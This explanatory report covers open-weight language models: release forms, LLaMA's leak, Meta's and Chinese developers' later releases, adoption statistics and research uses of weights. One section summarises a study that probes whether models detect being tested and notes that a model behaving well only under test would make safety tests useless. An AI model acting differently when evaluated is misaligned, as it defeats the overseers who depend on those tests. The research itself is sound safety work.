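# Open-Weight AI Models: LLaMA, Its Successors and the Spread of Ungoverned Variants

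## What is an open-weight model, and what does releasing one hand over?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, modify and pass on. The best known are language models, including LLaMA, which Meta introduced in February 2023, and the later DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families from Chinese companies. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets others use the model only through its own service or a partner's, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. According to *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks.

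### What the weights are

A GPT-style language model, named after OpenAI's GPT series, computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, which is how the model produces essays, computer code and chatbot answers.

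The weights, or parameters, are the numbers by which a model's layers multiply their inputs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing nodes. The models in *LLaMA* (2023) had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Training, rather than an engineer, sets their values. The program that carries out the arithmetic is short and much the same from model to model, so anyone who has the weights and such a program has the working model.

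Training goes in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text and, at each position, compares the computed probabilities with the token that really came next. The aim is to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(w) = − Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p_w is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to it, given everything before it. The lower the probability of the true token, the more it adds to the loss. An algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch of text. Bengio and colleagues write that for leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that development costs run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads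 the trained weights gets the model without paying for its development.

A newly pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions, because on the web a question is often followed by another question rather than an answer. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. All these stages adjust the same weights, so the model file has no separate safety component that the developer could lock before releasing it.

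### From hosted service to full release

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing all of it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, starting with models that outsiders cannot use at all. Four forms are enough for this report.

| Form of release | What an outsider gets | What the developer still controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning on the provider's machines | Weights, filters, logs, user accounts | GPT-5, Claude 4 |
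| Gated download | The weights, after an application or an agreement to terms | Who receives the first copy | LLaMA in 2023, offered to researchers |
| Open weights | The weights, for anyone | Licence terms | DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 |
| Full release | The weights, the training code, and the data or a full account of it | Licence terms, if any | OLMo, Pythia |

Gated download is much closer to open weights than to a hosted service, because the gate controls only who gets the file from the developer. Any recipient can defeat the gate by passing the file on.

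A model can also move down the table quickly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights during the roughly twelve days when the model was only a hosted service.

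### Why "open source" is usually the wrong name

Many developers call releases of this kind open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of that term for software, has written a separate Open Source AI Definition. It requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition requires the same code and data information from developers who advertise only "open source weights".

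Most open-weight releases fall short at this point because the developer publishes the weights and the code for running them but keeps the training code and the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports the results when volunteers tested the definition on real models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass under different licences. The Initiative regards these results as a trial of the definition and does not certify models.

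The main dispute was over training data. The definition lets a developer withhold data it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if it describes them in detail. Critics wanted developers to release all of the training data, arguing that anything less compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative answers that this would limit open-source AI to what developers can train on open data alone, which it considers a tiny niche. The critics are right at least about reproducibility. Another hospital could use a good description to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients, but nobody could check the original data.

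White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, a scheme from the Linux Foundation that appeared while the Initiative's definition was still a draft, pull apart two questions that the word "open" runs together. Completeness concerns which parts of the development work the developer has published. Openness concerns whether those parts carry licences free of restrictions on use. The framework has 17 components in three cumulative classes:

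- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model and the data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling": also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, with the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science": also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and copies of the weights from intermediate points in training.

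A restrictive licence on the weights disqualifies a release from all three, however much else the developer publishes.

The two standards have different requirements. A Class III release may lack the training code that the Initiative requires, and a Class I release must include the datasets themselves, while the Initiative would accept a description of them. The common case, weights under a restrictive licence with no training code or data, meets neither standard. White and colleagues call the practice of marketing such a release as open source "openwashing", and the accurate term for the release is "open-weight".

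### What it takes to run one

A published model file is useful only to people who can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a component from access to it, and divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill to use them) and utility (whether the model meets a person's needs, such as working in their language). Barriers to access affect well-meaning and malicious users alike. High hardware costs exclude both university labs and criminals, and a simple chat window makes the model usable by both.

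Memory is the main hardware constraint. A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in memory at once. The space they take in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation cuts this, often to 4 bits, by rounding the weights to a coarser scale, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. The LLaMA models labelled 7B and 65B have 6.7 billion and 65.2 billion weights.

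| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 5,560 GB | 1,390 GB |

Real files are somewhat bigger because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Debian's copy of the documentation for llama.cpp, a free program for running such models on ordinary computers, lists the two LLaMA models at 3.9 GB and 38.5 GB in this format. Running a model also requires working memory, for which Solaiman and colleagues allow about an extra 20 per cent.

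On that basis, LLaMA-65B at 16 bits takes about 156 GB and just fits on two of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre processors, which hold 80 GB each and cost roughly $25,000 apiece. At 4 bits it fits on one H100, or runs slowly on a desktop computer with 64 GB of ordinary memory. LLaMA-7B at 4 bits fits on a laptop. In April 2023, Justine (2023), a programmer who had worked on llama.cpp, wrote that the 30B model should run comfortably on a PC with 32 GB, and relayed a user's report of running the 13B model on an old Android phone. *LLaMA* reports that the 13B model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and would fill 350 GB at 16 bits.

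The largest open-weight models of 2026 are far too large for a hobbyist to run. The journalist 刘 (2026), in *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*, described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open model by parameter count, at the "3 trillion" level; Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives 2.8 trillion. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, whose design appears in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Nearly every layer contains 896 alternative blocks of weights, or "experts", and each token passes through 16 of them plus a small shared part, so only about 104 billion weights are used per token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

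The chipmaker AMD (2026) put the Kimi K3 files at 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than if every parameter were stored at 4 bits, because some parts stay at 16 bits. It ran the model on eight accelerators with about 2.5 terabytes of memory in total. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, also gives eight accelerators of that class as the minimum and recommends several machines for production traffic. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 问舟 (2026) noted that being able to download the model is very different from being able to run it locally, and that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it.

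People who don't own the hardware to run a model can rent it by the hour or pay a company that already runs the model. Solaiman and colleagues worked out the costs for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024. The processors to run it at 8 bits cost at least $200,000, while an outside host charged $5 per million tokens of input and $16 per million tokens of output. For the host's customers, using an open-weight model feels like using a closed one, except that the company running it is not the developer.

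### What the developer gives up

Every request to a model on the developer's own service passes through the developer's computers. The developer can log requests, search the logs for misuse, limit how many requests an account sends and, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, block a user at any time. A copy on someone else's machine sends no data back to the developer, who therefore does not know who is using it or for what, and cannot block them.

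Releasing a model's weights also does not release the filters that the developer runs around it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A filter is a part of the system, a separate program and often a smaller model, that checks a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classes as harmful.

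Releasing a model's weights also makes its flaws harder to fix. The operator of a hosted service can replace a flawed model for all users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and cannot make anyone install it. Businesses that built products on the old version have inherited its defects, and anyone who likes the flaw because it makes the model easier to misuse can keep the old file.

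A developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights, and withdrawal is the control that matters most if the model turns out to be dangerous. Hugging Face or GitHub can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but determined ones will find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer keeps whatever rights the licence gives it, but it mostly cannot identify the people it would enforce them against. Honest users benefit from this permanence because their local copy won't change without notice, as a hosted model can.

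Some of the control a developer gives up passes to the companies that host open-weight models for others. They can log, filter and ban just as a developer can, but the release doesn't require them to, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can try another. Because few people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home, hosts probably have more control over its ordinary users than anyone had over users of LLaMA-7B. A group that can afford eight accelerators can still avoid the hosts' controls by running the model itself.

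Safeguards, meaning any measures to prevent harmful use, are either in the weights or around the model. Refusals from safety training are in the weights, so every download includes them. The same is true of gaps in knowledge, where the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Filters, identity checks and monitoring are around the model and remain on the developer's servers. A developer may publish a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. Anyone who downloads the weights can also alter them, and with them the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. A safety test of the hosted product with all its filters running is therefore poor evidence about the same model as a download.

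## How did LLaMA spread, and who releases the leading open models now?

Meta intended the first LLaMA for researchers. On 24 February 2023 it announced the model and published, under a free-software licence, the code for running it, but it gave the weights only to people who applied for them. Meta decided case by case on applications from universities, government bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories, and the licence for the weights ruled out commercial use, but this arrangement lasted only one week.

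### The leak of March 2023

On 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent needs no central server, because everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. The link contains little more than a short code that identifies the file. The same day a GitHub user proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official documentation, on the pretext of saving Meta bandwidth. The next day another proposal there listed copies on Hugging Face.

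Meta sent Hugging Face takedown requests for copies of LLaMA on 6 March, calling them unauthorised distribution, and Hugging Face removed the copies. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a repository whose script fetched the weights from a mirror site. GitHub complied the next day.

Both companies complied with Meta's requests, but it made little difference. A takedown request works against a company that stores a file and can be held accountable for it. The torrent ran between private computers, whose owners Meta would have had to find and persuade one at a time. The GitHub notice covered only a script that any programmer could rewrite, not the weights. By then the weights had been circulating for seventeen days, and people had a convenient way to run them because Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, had published llama.cpp on 10 March. It ran a 4-bit copy of the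 smallest model on a MacBook.

People wanted the copies because LLaMA was very good for its size. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat the far larger GPT-3 on most reported tests. Meta's researchers had reasoned that running a model eventually costs more than training it, so they trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text, up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The small size made the leak matter more, because a student could run LLaMA-7B on a laptop, while few people could have run a leaked copy of GPT-3. Within two weeks of the leak, Stanford researchers had fine-tuned LLaMA-7B into Alpaca, a model that follows instructions.

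The leaked files were base models with no safety training, so users had no refusals to remove. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, raised concerns about this in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the model, and argued that it should have known LLaMA would spread widely with so little protection. They said, for example, that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, complied when asked to write a note from someone posing as a person's son who needs money to get out of trouble.

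### Meta opens its models, then closes the best ones

Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 to the public. The licence still had conditions, but it allowed most commercial use, and Meta no longer chose who could have the weights. Meta also added chat versions trained on human ratings of helpfulness and safety. Later releases followed the same pattern until 2026.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Who could get the weights |
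|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Approved researchers |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8 to 405 billion | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence |
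| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Not given at launch | Nobody outside Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Anyone, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | Anyone who accepts Meta's new licence |

Zuckerberg explained his reasons in an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. One commercial reason was that he did not want Meta to depend on another company's AI as it had depended on Apple's platforms. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) includes his complaint that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build on those platforms. He also wrote that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half the cost of a closed model such as GPT-4o. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away.

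Zuckerberg also argued that open models would keep power from concentrating "in the hands of a small number of companies" (Fortune, 2025), and that open software has historically been more secure because more people can inspect it. Time reported his view that governments and large companies, with their greater computing power, could use their own AI to keep smaller bad actors in check, provided everyone had models of a similar generation. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Time that not all large actors are benevolent, and that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama for their own ends. Zuckerberg's argument does not answer this objection, because it relies on the most powerful users of AI behaving well.

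Meta's commitment to releasing open weights always had conditions. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models' weights if a model's capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing the weights no longer seemed responsible. Llama 4 later disappointed many users and set off a dispute over a leaderboard score. A few months after that, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta had announced Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with about 2 trillion parameters, but never released it.

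Muse Spark replaced Llama in April 2026. Meta offered it through its own app and website and gave selected users a private preview of the API (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer could build on. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the release a pivot from the company's earlier open strategy. However, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

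The first of these was Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it on the larger model's outputs. At 4 bits its weights take about 15 GB, so it fits on a good home computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), the model card for the compressed version, confirms that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence. This standard open-source licence permits commercial use and modification and has no list of forbidden purposes, terms Meta never offered for Llama.

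On the day of Glimmer's release, Zuckerberg also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. In an accompanying essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he attacks the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October, but with stricter terms than Glimmer's. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers may adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

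Meta also had to change its safety case for Muse Spark. In April it had attributed the model's strong refusals partly to guardrails in its own service, and had judged the risks acceptable "given its deployment context". Downloaded weights don't come with those guardrails, so Meta gave the open version additional safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the result met the company's thresholds for release, and says a full evaluation report will follow "soon". Meta published the weights, which it cannot recall, before outsiders could read the full evidence that they were safe to release.

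Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, wrote that Meta had recently launched Muse Wonder, a system more advanced than Muse Spark Open, and intends to keep it proprietary. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company does not generally open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasted this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Meta's policy in 2026 is best described as releasing its second-best model, a change from July 2024, when it released its best model, Llama 3.1 405B.

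Cost may have had as much to do with the change as safety, though neither Wang nor Zuckerberg has given it as the reason. Training the largest Llama 3.1 took about seventy times as much computation as training the largest LLaMA, and Meta has since spent billions of dollars on researchers and data centres. Meta therefore has more reason to sell access to its best model than it had in 2023.

### How Chinese developers took the lead

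Chinese developers overtook Meta while Meta was still releasing all its models. The most detailed account, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), tracked about 1,500 open language models. In December 2024, the best Chinese open model, DeepSeek V3, passed the best American one on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

DeepSeek followed it in January 2025 with R1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It published the weights under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. Hardly anyone could run a model that large at home, but hosting companies ran it. By May 2026 R1 had 24.8 million downloads, more than any other open model above 250 billion parameters.

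DeepSeek built a few very large models, while Alibaba released many Qwen models in a wide range of sizes, including some that fit on a phone. The Qwen3 family, first released in April 2025, has 66 models. In February 2026, six of the small ones had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million.

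Lambert and Brand sort developers by the location of their headquarters. Their cumulative download totals begin in November 2023.

| Developer's home | By March 2025 | By March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models account for about 56 per cent of the downloads in the count, and Qwen alone for 46 per cent. Europe led briefly after ChatGPT appeared, thanks to two models from the French company Mistral. The United States led from the release of Llama 3 until late July 2025.

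Chinese models also gained on two other measures. The share of new variants on Hugging Face that were built on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models at many hosting companies, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the fourteen months to January 2026. The gap in quality was much smaller. Lambert and Brand attribute this difference to the fact that people who use open models tend to pick the best one available, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use.

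Positions on OpenRouter change fast because a customer can switch models by changing a line of code. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from 75.6 per cent in June 2025 to 31.1 per cent the following January. By then 27.2 per cent went to a model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released only in December. Meta's recorded share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model was among the ten most used open models, the only ones for which OpenRouter supplied monthly figures.

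Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, develops the GLM family, which has had a more uneven reception. GLM-5 did very well in downloads in its first month, but the earlier GLM 4.7 attracted little interest for a model its size.

The largest of these releases was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI unveiled on 17 July 2026. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. On 27 July, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face with a technical report and some of its training infrastructure, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

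The release let other companies serve the customers Moonshot had turned away. The programmer Simon Willison noted that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A developer short of chips can gain users this way, but it loses revenue to the companies hosting its model. Moonshot wrote its licence with that in mind.

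Lv's description of the K3 licence as a modified MIT licence better fits the licence for the earlier Kimi K2, which added only a requirement to display the model's name in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue (Willison, 2026). The K3 clause Willison quotes requires a hosting business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Meta's clause for Muse Spark Open, three months later, applies the same threshold to the same kind of business. Both companies let almost everyone use the model for free and charge the firms that would compete with them to host it.

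### The American models

Other American companies besides Meta also release open-weight models. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, in versions of about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Nvidia, whose chips most developers train on, publishes the Nemotron family. Google has Gemma, now in its fourth generation, and Amazon has Ergo.

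Total downloads make this group look weak. By late March 2026 Nvidia's models had 30.7 million downloads since the previous August, a small fraction of Qwen's total. OpenAI had done better, with 79 million since July 2025 from a handful of models. But totals favour families with many small members and a long history, so Lambert and Brand devised a score that compares each model with others of its size and age:

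RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

RAM stands for Relative Adoption Metric. D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release. C₁₀ is the number the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class, b, had at the same age. A score of 1 means a new model matches the tenth-place model, and a higher score means it is ahead.

The larger gpt-oss scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super fell from an initial 17.0 to 11.0 after 60 days, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Lambert and Brand read these scores as a sign that American models remain relatively popular, but part of the effect comes from weak competition. Both American models have between 100 and 250 billion parameters, and few developers have released a popular model in that size class. The larger gpt-oss had 37.8 million downloads, while the runner-up had 6.1 million. GLM-5, a Chinese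 model in the largest size class, reached 20.2 after 30 days, about the same score as gpt-oss.

Chinese dominance also looks less complete in the download rankings of individual models. Lambert and Brand's lists of May 2026 divide models into seven size classes, and an American model is the most downloaded in four of them. Llama 3.1 leads two, from 7 to 9 billion parameters and from 50 to 100 billion, and gpt-oss leads the other two. Llama 3.1 was almost two years old by then, but companies that have built a product on a model often have little reason to replace it, and the old Llama weights stay available whatever Meta does next.

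The most recent comparison of the models' abilities comes from Meta's own table for Muse Spark Open, which Riley reported. On JobBench, which tests AI agents on work tasks, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, compared with 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 31.1 for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 76.4, behind Kimi K3 (85), GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. It beat every listed rival, including the Chinese models, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can work out which software tools a task needs. Developers choose which tests to publish, so the coding result, which is unfavorable to Meta, is the most credible of the three.

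### What the counts leave out

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a machine requests a model's files. A company that tests its software automatically may add hundreds of downloads a day for the same small model, while a hosting company that downloads Kimi K3 once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Download counts therefore overstate the use of small models relative to large ones, and much of Qwen's lead comes from small models. About three quarters of all downloads in Lambert and Brand's count are of models below 10 billion parameters.

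Copies distributed elsewhere, such as through the Chinese platform ModelScope or a cloud provider's own store, do not appear. The copies of LLaMA shared by torrent would not have appeared either.

Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025) used better data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, drawing on Hugging Face's internal records back to June 2020, with repeated downloads removed. They warn that the public figures are less precise. Lambert and Brand filtered suspicious spikes out of their older data but not out of the data after July 2025, when Qwen pulled away. They also campaign for more investment in open models in America, and a large Chinese lead helps their case. However, the OpenRouter figures, which come from a separate source with different flaws, show an even larger Chinese share.

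The national labels are based on where a developer has its headquarters, not where a model's users are. They also don't show whether a model was built from another country's model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B counts as Chinese because DeepSeek released it, but DeepSeek made it by further training Meta's weights.

Looking at what people report using avoids the problems with download counts. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that work with language models. Among papers that relied on a single model family, 22 per cent used Qwen, 1.9 per cent Gemma and 0.7 per cent gpt-oss. Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of the open-weight choices in that group, close to their 56 per cent share of downloads. Qwen also appeared in 62.1 per cent of the 2026 papers that covered several families, although a paper that compares many models may include Qwen only for completeness.

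Automated test servers can inflate download counts but not counts of research papers, so the agreement between the two measures is good evidence that the Chinese lead is real. The size of that lead among businesses remains uncertain, because researchers are not typical users and papers cannot show what companies run in private. The download series also ends before Kimi K3, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open came out, so it cannot show whether Meta's return has won back any of the users it lost.

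## What do open weights make possible for researchers, users and competitors?

Researchers use open-weight models for many kinds of work that hosted services don't allow. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models. In nearly all the closed-model papers, researchers only sent prompts and examined the answers. Of the papers that needed weights, 67 per cent involved fine-tuning a model, 27 per cent examining its internals and 27 per cent compressing it. Smaller shares involved continuing its pretraining, merging it with another model, altering its design or measuring how it ran on particular chips.

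Miller and colleagues chose the first group of papers because the research required model weights, so these percentages don't show how common such work is in AI research as a whole. But some of this work has had wide influence. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 to demonstrate a way of handling long texts with less memory and computation, and at least seven other papers in the sample used their method.

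Some closed developers offer fine-tuning as a service, within narrow limits. The OpenAI service that Miller and colleagues examined accepted a training file of at most 512 megabytes and a handful of settings. It reported loss and accuracy during training. The customer got a changed model but could not see what had changed inside it.

### Reading and editing a model's internals

A model's activations are the numbers that each layer produces for every token. A hosted service normally returns only the text, but anyone who runs the weights can record the activations at any layer, which shows what information the model has at that point. They can also change the activations partway through and see whether the output changes.

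Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used both techniques to study whether models can tell that someone is testing them. This matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would make safety tests useless. They took six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters and used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair indicated that the model was talking to a real user, the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer they averaged the difference in activations:

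v = (1/16) Σ [a(user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

Here a is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, and v is a direction from "test" towards "real use". They scored a new prompt by measuring how far its activations lay along v.

They then applied the scores to real conversations and to questions from an honesty test. In all six models, the best layer separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the method correctly ranks a random pair with one example from each group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The separation is moderate and comes from the best of many layers. Real conversations also differ from test questions in style and subject.

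The models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Another model, acting as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers, and the models mostly didn't mention a test on the prompts that produced the most test-like activations. Heidari and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the "test" side in four of the models during writing. This made three of them mention being tested more, by up to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in the smaller Olmo model. Someone who could read only the answers would have concluded that these models rarely detected tests.

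A second experiment, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), tested whether models can report on their own internals, which would make direct access less necessary. Researchers altered the computation inside eight open-weight models and compared the models' reports with those they gave after sham alterations. The reports were no better than guessing. Simple classifiers that read the activations detected the same alterations with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A model fine-tuned to report such alterations did so almost perfectly under the same procedure, so the test could detect accurate reports. At least for this kind of alteration, researchers cannot rely on asking a model instead of examining its internals.

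### Repeating an experiment

A scientist can repeat an experiment on a model only if the same model still exists. The provider of a hosted model can change it without notice or shut it down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology. Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3 per cent of those 20,575 relied on at least one version that its provider had shut down, and 1,348 had lost every closed model they used from these companies. These are minimum figures, because many papers give only a name such as "ChatGPT". Only 14 per cent of the mentions specified an exact version.

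Biomedical papers also often rely on models that providers soon retire. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of models in research abstracts. In about 42 per cent of cases, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after its retirement. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in one study were gone within three months of the measurements.

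A saved weights file avoids this problem. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore recommend using open-weight models for work that must stay reproducible and archiving the weights alongside the paper. The researcher still has to record the prompts, the settings and the exact file, because a 4-bit copy can give different answers from the 16-bit original. Even then, small differences in how chips round numbers can occasionally change a word in the output.

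Retired models are only one obstacle to reproducing this research. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started from 69 articles that used OpenAI's services, and its researchers could partly reproduce only two. The studies had largely the same problems as other software-engineering research, the researchers found, so open weights would have removed only one cause of failure.

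### What the weights don't show

Open weights let others repeat an experiment on a finished model, but not the training that produced it. They also don't show what was in the training data.

| Task | Hosted service | Open weights | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the same model again years later | Only if the provider keeps it running | Yes | Yes |
| Read and edit activations | Rarely, and within limits | Yes | Yes |
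| Search the training data for test questions | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat the training | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, lists outside checks on developers' claims as a main benefit of releasing weights. But it acknowledges that nobody can fully reproduce a model's training without the datasets and training code.

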